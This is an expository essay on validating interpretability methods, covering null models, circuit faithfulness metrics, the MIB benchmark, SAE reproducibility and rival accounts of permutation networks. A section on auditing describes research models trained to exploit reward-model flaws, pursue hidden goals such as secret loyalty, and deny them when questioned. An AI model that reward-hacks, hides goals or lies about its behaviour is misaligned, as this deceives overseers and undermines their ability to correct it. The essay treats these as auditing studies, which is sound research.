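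In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The random versions of the model kept the trained embeddings. Those embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, so they accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better, and by the end of the model the difference from random layers was highly significant. The model had therefore learned something about geography in its layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. In all three experiments, the useful measure is how much the trained model improves on the random one.

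### Choosing a null model

A fully random network is only one possible comparison, and each null model tests a different claim:

| Null model | What it keeps | What a higher score on the real model suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained model and the texts | The probe has not merely memorised its examples |
| All weights random | The architecture and the texts | Training contributed something |
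| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the model learned about single tokens | The layers added to it |
| One block of layers random | The rest of the trained model | That block matters |
| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Individual neurons matter, not just directions |
| Partly trained model | What the model learned early on | Later training contributed something |

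A null model is useful only if it removes what the researcher claims to have found. For example, a standard linear probe will usually do just as well on rotated activations, since its weights can be rotated to match. That test is therefore uninformative about the probe, although it would be a good test of a claim about one particular neuron. Shuffling the labels would not have revealed the problem with the sentiment probes on random networks, because those probes relied on a real relationship between words and labels.

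Some of these tests take little compute because researchers can shuffle labels or rotate activations without running the model again. Testing an SAE properly takes more, because researchers must train a separate SAE on each random network. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end processor to train each of their SAEs, so training SAEs for 20 random networks would take about 240 hours.

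### The signal of structure

Some discoveries seem too striking to need such tests. Hooke, for example, announced that cork was made up of cells without first comparing his microscope with a broken one. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn argue that interpretability researchers can sometimes rely on the "signal of structure", a pattern so complex and detailed that it can't be noise or an artefact of measurement and must reflect something in the object being studied, even if nobody yet understands what.

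Hooke's drawing of cells, for example, shows a sheet of irregular compartments that fit together. A flaw in a lens can produce a flare or a blur, but not a pattern like that. The globules that early microscopes seemed to show in living tissue were much simpler shapes, which lenses could produce more easily.

Another example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier with neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. Researchers looked at the weights connecting these curve detectors in successive layers and found that detectors for similar angles excite each other, detectors for opposite angles inhibit each other, and the weights trace out the shape of the curves. Olah and Jermyn write that people may disagree about what this pattern means, but that something is clearly there.

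They add that such findings remain valid even if the researcher selected them. Hooke's cells would be real even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first. The arithmetic of multiple comparisons supports this if the pattern is unlikely enough. If noise would produce a pattern once in a billion specimens, searching a thousand specimens raises the chance of finding it to only about one in a million. Each of the salmon's voxels had a one in a thousand chance of looking active because of noise, so searching 8,064 of them was bound to turn up some.

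Olah and Jermyn treat structure in a method's results as a signal that the method reveals something about the network, but they make an exception for saliency maps. Some of these maps look highly structured, but most of the structure comes from the original image, so it is not clear that they reveal anything about the network. Before relying on structure as a signal, a researcher has to consider every other possible source of the pattern.

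Researchers can rule out the method as the source of the pattern in curve detectors because they read the weights directly, without using images. The weights started out random, so the detailed pattern must have come from training. Ruling out the method is harder for SAE features. A feature that responds to a hundred passages about economic development is too orderly to be noise, but the order could come from the passages, the SAE's training or the language model that named the feature. Heap and colleagues showed that random networks also produce features with orderly examples and convincing descriptions. Researchers therefore need to compare such features with those from a random network, however obvious the result looks.

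## Testing accuracy where the right answer is known

Neuroscientists cannot check their methods' results against a known description of how a brain works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried those methods on a chip that engineers understand completely, the processor of an early Atari games console. Using a simulation, they could see the state of each of the chip's 3,510 transistors. They recorded the chip as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the three games the way a neuroscientist would treat an animal's behaviours.

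In one experiment, researchers disabled a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three video games still ran, much as neuroscientists study damage to part of a brain. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of 1,565 others made no difference. The remaining 385 mattered for only one or two games. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was specific to that game, but these transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that aren't specific to any game.

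Other methods also gave results that looked like findings. Some transistors' activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five that the researchers plotted was directly involved in setting that brightness. A method for tracing influence between regions of the chip found some real links but missed an obvious one in Pitfall. The researchers also rebuilt the whole chip's activity from six underlying patterns, which is similar to what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does with activations. Some of the patterns correctly matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but these matches explained little about how the chip computes.

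Jonas and Kording knew what a good explanation would look like, because electrical engineering students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, performs an operation such as an addition and stores the result. None of the methods led to that description, even with perfect data. Jonas and Kording accept that a brain differs from a processor in many ways, and that disabling transistors might have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single operation. But the chip is much simpler than a brain, so they recommend trying methods on such systems first. Interpretability researchers can also build the test system themselves.

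### Building a system with a known answer

One way to know the right answer is to write the algorithm before building the network. The compiler Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer that carries out exactly that program. Researchers can also train a more ordinary network to carry out a chosen algorithm. They copy activations between runs on different inputs and penalise the network unless its output changes as it would under that algorithm. Sharkey and colleagues list both approaches as ways to build benchmarks, and InterpBench is a collection of networks made for benchmarking.

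Another way is to control the data. In FunnyBirds, a set of artificial pictures, each bird consists of separate parts such as a beak and wings, and certain parts determine its species. Researchers can delete the wings cleanly and see how the classifier's score changes. In a photograph they would have to fill the hole with something, and the filling could itself affect the classifier. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended this approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series. They define the true importance of a part as:

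importance = f(x) − f(x without the part)

Here f(x) is the classifier's score for input x. If the score is 0.9 for the complete bird and 0.3 without wings, the wings have an importance of 0.6. The definition concerns what the classifier uses, which may not be what the researchers used to determine the species when they made the pictures. If the wings defined the species but the classifier learned to rely on the beak, a good explanation would point to the beak. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine widely used explanation methods and found significant limitations.

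The formula works poorly when a classifier can reach its answer in two ways. If the classifier can recognise a species from either the beak or the wings, deleting only one changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero. An explanation that correctly named both parts would then score badly. Removing parts together would reveal their importance, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. The same problem arises inside language models.

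Researchers can also train a language model to pursue a hidden goal, then ask people who don't know the goal to find it. This tests a whole investigation, including the investigators' judgement about which methods to use.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

When researchers find a circuit in an ordinary model, they have no known correct circuit to compare it with, so they measure how well it reproduces the model's behavior. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification.

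GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that move information between positions in the text independently of one another. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads that works in three main steps. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to make later heads attend less to "John". The later heads, called name movers, then copy the name they attend to most, "Mary", into the output.

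To measure performance, the researchers took the model's scores before they are converted into probabilities and subtracted the wrong name's score from the right name's. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times (e^3.56) as probable as the wrong one. They then ran the circuit alone by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. These averages still indicate that a name should come next, but not which name.

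In the formulas below, M is the model, C is the circuit and F is the average score difference. M∖K is the model with a set of components K removed.

**Faithfulness gap** = |F(M) − F(C)|

A faithful circuit scores close to the full model. The gap for the 26-head circuit was 0.46, so the circuit scored 3.56 − 0.46 = 3.10. This is 87% of the full model's score, which matches the reported figure.

**Incompleteness** = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

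Incompleteness is the gap between the circuit's score and the model's score after removing the same set K of circuit components from both. It should be small for every K. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, each of which can score 3 alone, and a researcher finds only one of them. The circuit and the model both score 3, so the faithfulness gap is zero. But if the researcher removes the known mechanism from both, the circuit drops to 0 while the model still scores 3. The incompleteness is 3, which shows that the circuit is missing something.

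GPT-2 contains such backups. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, performance fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

**Minimality score** = |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

A circuit is minimal if, for each component v, researchers can find some set K that makes this score large. In the example with two mechanisms, removing part of one has no effect until the other is gone, so K must be the other mechanism. Every component of the GPT-2 circuit passed, although the researchers counted a change as small as 1% of the model's logit difference of 3.56 as enough to pass.

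Completeness was harder to establish. Even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. The circuit did well when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. They then searched for the worst case by building up K one component at a time, and found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09. This is also 87% of 3.56, but high incompleteness is bad because it means the circuit and the model behaved very differently after the removal.

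Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that work against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Judged by faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would have seemed the better explanation, but removing random sets or whole classes of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete.

The researchers also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. This is good evidence that repetition matters, although the researchers admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

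### How the method of removal changes the score

The 87% figure comes from one way of removing components. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. Researchers can replace an activation with zeros, an average or its value on a different input. They can replace a head's whole output or only what it sends to one other component (an edge), and they can do this at every word or only at certain positions.

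When Miller and colleagues varied these choices on the GPT-2 circuit, some versions gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit gives the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model does. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which removed edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

Even the order of the arithmetic affects the result. The original study averaged the score differences over all sentences before calculating a percentage. The alternative is to calculate a percentage for each sentence and then average. Suppose the model's differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the original method gives 100%, but errors in opposite directions have cancelled out. The separate percentages are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On the real data, a few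 sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model barely prefers one name over the other.

Even when a network's program is known, two procedures for testing whether an edge matters can give different results that are both correct. Miller and colleagues examined a compiled transformer that reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The program uses one of the network's edges only for information about position, which is the same for every input. If researchers replace the edge's activation with its value on another input, nothing changes, so the edge seems unnecessary. If they replace it with zeros, they remove information that the program uses.

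Earlier researchers had counted this edge as part of the true circuit, but the discovery methods they tested replaced activations with values from other inputs, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues changed the answer key to match those replacements and had all three methods work on edges, every method recovered the circuit perfectly. To define a circuit, researchers therefore have to decide which part of the behaviour they want to explain, even when they know the program. In the GPT-2 example, replacing heads with averages tests only how the model chooses between names, while replacing them with zeros also tests for whatever makes it produce a name at all.

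A single percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on the question and procedure the researchers chose. Circuits are not arbitrary, though, since a circuit can clearly pass or fail once those choices are fixed. Two percentages are comparable only if the researchers made the same choices.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), standardizes these choices by supplying the tasks, models and replacement inputs. Researchers can try their methods on a public test set, but the leaderboard uses a private one. The four main tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small and three newer ones with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

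MIB has one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables. In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's connections by importance, and the benchmark tests circuits of several sizes. It calculates faithfulness as:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures preference for the right answer, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A circuit that matches the model has an f of 1. The benchmark then combines the results across circuit sizes k, from 0 to 1:

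CPR = ∫ f dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that perform the task better, even if they outdo the model, while the circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that behave more like the model. If f were 1.4 at every circuit size, CPR would be 1.4, which looks better than a perfect copy's 1.0, but CMD would be 0.4, which is worse than a perfect copy's 0. CMD is therefore more useful to someone who wants to explain a model, including its mistakes.

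The correct circuit is unknown for most of the benchmark, but Mueller and colleagues trained one network to contain a chosen circuit for indirect object identification. On this network, they score each method by how reliably it ranks true edges above false ones. Random ranking would score about 0.5. The table compares these scores with CMD scores on the same task in two ordinary models.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
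|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, several steps on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching, one step | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, several steps on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact patching replaces one edge at a time and measures the effect, so it needs a separate run for each edge. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once, and versions that take several steps improve the estimate. The version that takes several steps on inputs did best across the whole benchmark.

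Exact patching had the lowest CMD of the five on GPT-2 but did worse than a random ranking on the circuit with a known answer. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because replacing edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. The random ranking scored 0.44 instead of 0.5, so small differences in that column may be noise, but the gap between 0.28 and 0.81 is large. A method can find a circuit that imitates one model very well and still fail on another model where the answer is known. The benchmark has only one such network, so it is hard to tell how often this happens.

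The other track tests whether a method can find a particular variable in a model's activations. For example, a person who adds 17 and 25 carries a one from the units to the tens. If researchers replace this one with the zero carried in 30 + 47, the answer should change from 42 to 32. They look for a part of the activations that has this effect when they copy it from the model's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25.

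Distributed alignment search, which learns directions by training on the desired effect, usually did best, as expected, since the other methods could only choose among existing features. SAE features did no better than the individual numbers in the activation. In Llama-3.1, for example, distributed alignment search isolated the position of the correct multiple-choice answer with an average success rate of 77% across layers, compared with 66% for the individual numbers and 58% for SAE features.

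None of the methods did well at finding the variable for the carried one in addition. Results were at chance for Gemma-2 and reached 65% in the best layer of Llama-3.1. The "right answer" here is only a hypothesis that the models carry when they add, so a low score could mean either that the methods missed the variable or that the models add without carrying.

### Results since the first leaderboard

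*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and one team entered two for finding variables. Combining the rankings of several circuit methods worked well, as did discarding edges whose effect switched between helping and hurting on different samples of the data. But the best method depended on the measure. A combination of four methods achieved a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2, so its circuits favored the right answer far more strongly than the model did. Discarding unstable edges gave especially good CMD scores, except on the multiple-choice task in Llama-3.1, where its score of 0.45 was worse than the 0.09 for one-step attribution patching.

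The published results include no scores for the new circuit methods on the network with a known circuit. The new methods improved agreement with ordinary models, but it is unclear whether they also got better at finding the true edges.

One task in the variable track is to isolate a fact about a city, such as its country. A non-linear version of distributed alignment search raised average success on this task in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, as Sutter and colleagues had shown with random networks. A simpler, less flexible version also reached 70%, which is somewhat reassuring, but neither result replaces a test on a network that lacks the variable.

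Researchers were still using the benchmark in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used the circuit track to check a new attribution method on Llama-3.1. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared its own method with a rival on twelve combinations of model and task. The rival had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the model's performance. Judging by CPR alone would have been misleading, because the rival's circuits resembled the model less. Their average CMD was about 0.92, against 0.24 for the paper's own method, as calculated from the reported totals.

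These tests also check only whether a method finds the right parts. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that earlier circuit benchmarks do not check whether anyone has correctly explained what the parts do. It uses InterpBench to test explanations written by AI agents. Researchers can find the right parts and still describe them wrongly. On the Atari chip, the list of transistors that Donkey Kong needed was correct, but it would have been a mistake to call them "Donkey Kong transistors".

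### Looking for a hidden goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an exercise like the one Amodei described. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. The researchers trained a language model on documents describing invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The language model also exploited flaws it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggested that it had acquired a general goal of pleasing reward models.

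Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found it, using techniques that included SAEs, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the goal.

This result is evidence that an investigation with full access can succeed. It is weaker evidence for interpretability in particular, because the losing team lacked the training data as well as the weights. A fairer test of SAEs would give two groups of teams the same data and let only one group use SAEs, with enough teams in each to allow for differences in skill.

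Testing a method on a single hidden goal can't show how often it succeeds, so later researchers built larger collections of test models. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. The researchers trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. They gave an AI agent different tools and measured how often it identified the behaviour. Tools for examining the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only generated varied prompts. Some tools worked well when tested alone but did not help the agent.

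### Whether planted mechanisms are easier to find

A planted mechanism may be easier to find than one that developed by itself. If so, success in all these tests would overstate how well a method works on ordinary models. Compiled networks provide some support for this worry. They run short programs, and all three discovery methods recovered one of those programs perfectly, whereas the GPT-2 circuit failed its hardest completeness test. GPT-2 also has backup heads, which a compiled network doesn't need. Mueller and colleagues note that existing benchmarks with known circuits use relatively simple tasks, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that focusing on toy models could encourage methods that fail in more realistic settings.

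Planting a hidden goal can also leave traces. In the auditing game, the training data included documents about the flaws that the model exploited. A goal that arose by accident would probably leave no such documents. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found a similar problem inside models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They compared models' activations before and after training on a narrow topic, and the difference revealed the topic even when the models were reading the first few words of unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training largely removed this trace. In *AuditBench*, the agent also found behaviours more easily when the researchers had planted them with documents rather than example conversations.

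However, many methods have failed on planted mechanisms. Exact patching did worse than chance on the known circuit, and the neuroscience methods failed on a chip that engineers had designed to be orderly. Some planted goals may even be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers train the model to conceal them, while an accidental fault may not have been concealed.

Researchers therefore usually learn more when a method fails on a planted mechanism than when it succeeds, but a failure isn't decisive. SAEs are designed on the assumption that a network stores many overlapping patterns. A compiled network may not, so an SAE could fail there and still work on a language model. Researchers can reduce both problems by planting the same mechanism in several ways, for example with documents, example conversations and ordinary text mixed in. A method that succeeds on all of them is less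 likely to be detecting traces of the planting instead of the mechanism.

Researchers can also test an explanation of a natural mechanism by rebuilding the mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues describe a team that replaced parts of an image classifier's curve detectors with simple handmade versions based on the team's explanation. Nobody had planted the curve detectors, so this check avoids the objection to tests that use planted mechanisms. But it takes a lot of work for each mechanism and gives little evidence of how often the method that found the explanation goes wrong.

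## Checking agreement between runs and researchers, and how far results carry over

Researchers rarely know the correct explanation of an ordinary model's behaviour, but they can still ask the same question about the same model again, changing only the random seed, an arbitrary setting or the research team. If the answer changes, it depended on something other than the model, so it is not objective. They can also apply the method to new inputs, tasks and models to see where it works.

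Two conflicting descriptions of one model cannot both be fully right. But if a probe works on film reviews and fails on legal contracts, both results may be sound, and the researcher has learned where the method stops working.

### SAEs that differ only in their seed

An SAE starts training from random weights, which a computer generates from a number called the seed. If SAEs find the features a model really uses, the seed should affect only the order in which the dictionary lists them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose tested this on one layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 dictionary entries, on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and changed only the seed.

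To compare the dictionaries, Paulo and Belrose paired up their entries. Each entry has one direction in the encoder and another in the decoder, so they matched the entries twice, once by each direction. Each time, an algorithm gave every entry in one SAE its own partner in the other, maximizing the average similarity. They counted an entry as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. This allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, which is generous because two random directions in a space this large are almost always close to a right angle.

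Only 42% of the entries were shared. The figure was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 entries trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched entries had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of whether it predicted where the entry was active. The algorithm paired it with an entry that was active on short strings of letters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have learned of the country-name feature.

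Agreement depends on how researchers build the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and more with longer training. Overlap was also higher for SAEs that penalise total activity, as in the standard formula, than for a newer type that keeps a fixed number of entries active. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used the older type and smaller dictionaries, found that SAEs shared more than 90% of their entries. The 30% figure therefore doesn't apply to all SAEs, but the trend with dictionary size is unfavourable because researchers usually want larger dictionaries for larger models.

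In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated, for each dictionary entry, the probability that a similar one would appear in an independently trained SAE. Stable entries accounted for most of the SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable entries had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

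However, the unstable entries were not just noise, because groups of them covered the same small region of the activation space in different SAEs, though they divided it up differently. Two surveyors could similarly describe every point in a field accurately while using different axes, one north and east, the other north-east and north-west. In such cases a researcher can report the region with some confidence, but not the individual entries.

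Training several SAEs and keeping the entries that recur is a sensible precaution, but like Regnault's comparisons of thermometers, it can rule results out but not confirm them. SAEs trained on a network with random weights might also agree with one another, so checking for recurrence does not replace a comparison with such a network.

### Two accounts of one kind of network

Different teams can also disagree. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes how neuroscience research groups analysed the same brain scans to answer the same question and got different results. The clearest case in interpretability, cited by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, is a disagreement about small networks that learn to combine permutations.

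There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, one for each possible order. Each network received two shuffles and had to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine this way a group. The networks had only one hidden layer, and researchers could test them on every possible input.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. A matrix is a grid of numbers that can stand for a rotation or reflection, and multiplying two matrices gives the effect of doing one movement after the other. In this account, the network turns shuffles a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores every candidate answer c:

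score(c) = tr( ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹) )

Here c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c has the same effect as the two shuffles combined. On a twelve-hour clock, where the matrices are rotations, the formula becomes 2 cos(30° × (a + b − c)). For 5 + 9, the correct answer, 2, gets the maximum score of 2, while 3 gets about 1.73 and 8 gets −2.

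Chughtai and colleagues found that two patterns predicted by this account explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. They also reported finding the matrices in the network's weights and the matrix product in its neurons.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. In their account, neurons track where single cards go. Suppose a neuron checks whether card 1 ends up in position 5. The first shuffle moves card 1 to some position k, and the second moves the card in position m to position 5, so card 1 arrives there only if k and m are the same. The neuron assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions, then subtracts the number for k from the number for m. If both are position 2, the result is 2 − 2 = 0. If k is position 2 and m is position 4, the result is −2 − 2 =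 −4. A zero therefore means that card 1 is in position 5, and similar checks for all 25 combinations of card and position identify the combined shuffle.

All the shuffles that send card 1 to position 5 form what mathematicians call a coset. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five-card shuffles and tested their account by altering the networks. In that account two numbers cancel, so reversing the sign of both should do no harm, but reversing only one should ruin the answer. Accuracy was 100% with both signs reversed and 0% with only one reversed. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a simple case where the matrices are single numbers, and argued that much of the earlier evidence for it fitted cosets equally well.

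The dispute was a good example of the open criticism that Longino thinks objectivity depends on. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

### What later work made of the dispute

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but hadn't explained how the neurons work together. Their own account connects the two teams' descriptions. Four cards can be matched to the numbered corners of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. Every shuffle then corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron, which a matrix can represent. The shuffles that send corner 1 to corner 3 form a coset. Wu and colleagues found sets of points like these corners in the networks'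 weights. For five cards, the main shape has five corners in four dimensions.

The new account also explains why networks in the earlier results learned one type of matrix much more often than another of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, the common type needs at least 5² = 25 neurons because its smallest suitable set has five points, while the rare type needs at least 10² = 100 because its smallest suitable set has ten.

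The researchers tested the accounts by turning each into a compact proof of a network's minimum accuracy. They trained 100 networks on five-card shuffles. Proofs based on their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks but guaranteed nothing for roughly half, so they claim to understand only about half of the networks. Proofs based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network. This is weaker evidence against the coset account than it seems, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves many choices, and researchers with a rival account made them.

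They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. An intervention supports one explanation over another only if the two predict different outcomes, so these interventions were weaker evidence for the coset account over its rivals than they had seemed.

Two later proofs help to explain the specialised neurons that Chughtai and colleagues saw. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that training makes each neuron settle on one basic type of matrix representation. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sequential Group Composition* that two-layer networks learn these types one at a time in a related task. But the proof by He and colleagues is for networks that square each neuron's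 input and train on every possible pair, unlike the networks in the original dispute. It therefore does not settle how those earlier networks combine their neurons.

A similar dispute arose over clock arithmetic, for which researchers had described two different circuits, "clock" and "pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents them as two implementations of a single, more general algorithm, much as the same program can compile into different machine code.

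Some disagreement comes from the networks themselves. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained from different seeds learned different sets of matrix types, in different orders. Two teams that study separately trained networks could therefore give different explanations and both be right. To test whether a method is objective, researchers have to repeat the analysis on the same network.

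### When the evidence fits several explanations

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one of the permitted kind that fits the available evidence. If several incompatible explanations fit equally well, the method could return any of them, and more evidence of the same sort will not help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces this problem to two sources, which need different remedies.

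Underspecification mainly affects methods that predict something from data, such as probes and SAEs. If a researcher trains a probe on 1,000 reviews and each activation contains 4,096 numbers, infinitely many sets of weights will usually label all 1,000 reviews correctly, but they may label the next review differently. Researchers can address this by permitting fewer explanations, for example by penalising large weights so that one set comes out best. The penalty is an assumption that helps make the answer unique, and researchers should report it as one.

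Overdetermination occurs when a model has several mechanisms that would each produce the behaviour alone. It mainly affects methods that remove or replace parts of a model. Researchers can address it by asking more probing questions, usually through more targeted interventions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a tiny example. A model receives an input X that is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. A researcher tests four possible circuits by setting every component outside the circuit to 0:

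| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns show the usual faithfulness test, which three circuits pass perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates the one with both components and leaves the A-only and B-only circuits tied. No general preference for simplicity can break the tie, because the two components are interchangeable. Forcing one component to 1 does break it. For example, changing A affects the full model's output but not the B-only circuit's, so only the circuit with both components matches the full model in every column.

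The smallest circuit was therefore the wrong choice for predicting what would happen after a change to the model. If the researcher could run only the first two tests, it would be fair to report that either component suffices and that the evidence is not enough to choose between them.

Choosing the right intervention was easy here because the design was known. In a language model, a backup mechanism may become active only in certain circumstances. In GPT-2, for example, backup heads became active when researchers removed the name mover heads. Researchers have to search for the interventions that would reveal such a mechanism.

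### Counting the explanations of a toy network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues measured how many explanations can fit one network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. This function can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

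The network was small enough for the researchers to try every circuit. They found 85 that computed the function perfectly when run alone. They then listed the ways to label each circuit's neurons as logical steps consistent with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 such labellings, which gives about 45,500 labelled circuits in total, most of them incompatible with each other.

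They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that responded to interventions as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches found by starting from an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond about four functions did not reduce it further.

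These counts probably overstate the problem for larger models in one respect. "Exclusive or" has only four different inputs, apart from a little added noise, so there is little evidence to rule explanations out. The 85 circuits also only had to match the network's outputs, and a completeness test like the one for GPT-2 might reject many of them. But the 159 matches had already passed an intervention test, and in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

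### Whether to expect one true explanation

Realists about explanations hold that a network carries out a particular algorithm, which researchers should try to discover. On this view, a toy network has many explanations only because the tests are weak, and better tests would rule out all but one. The dispute over shuffles gives realists some encouragement, since two accounts that seemed incompatible turned out to describe parts of the same structure.

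A pragmatist regards an explanation as a tool for predicting or controlling the network, so several explanations can be good for different purposes without anyone having to decide which is true. Paulo and Belrose take this view of SAEs when they describe a dictionary as one useful way to divide up activations. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

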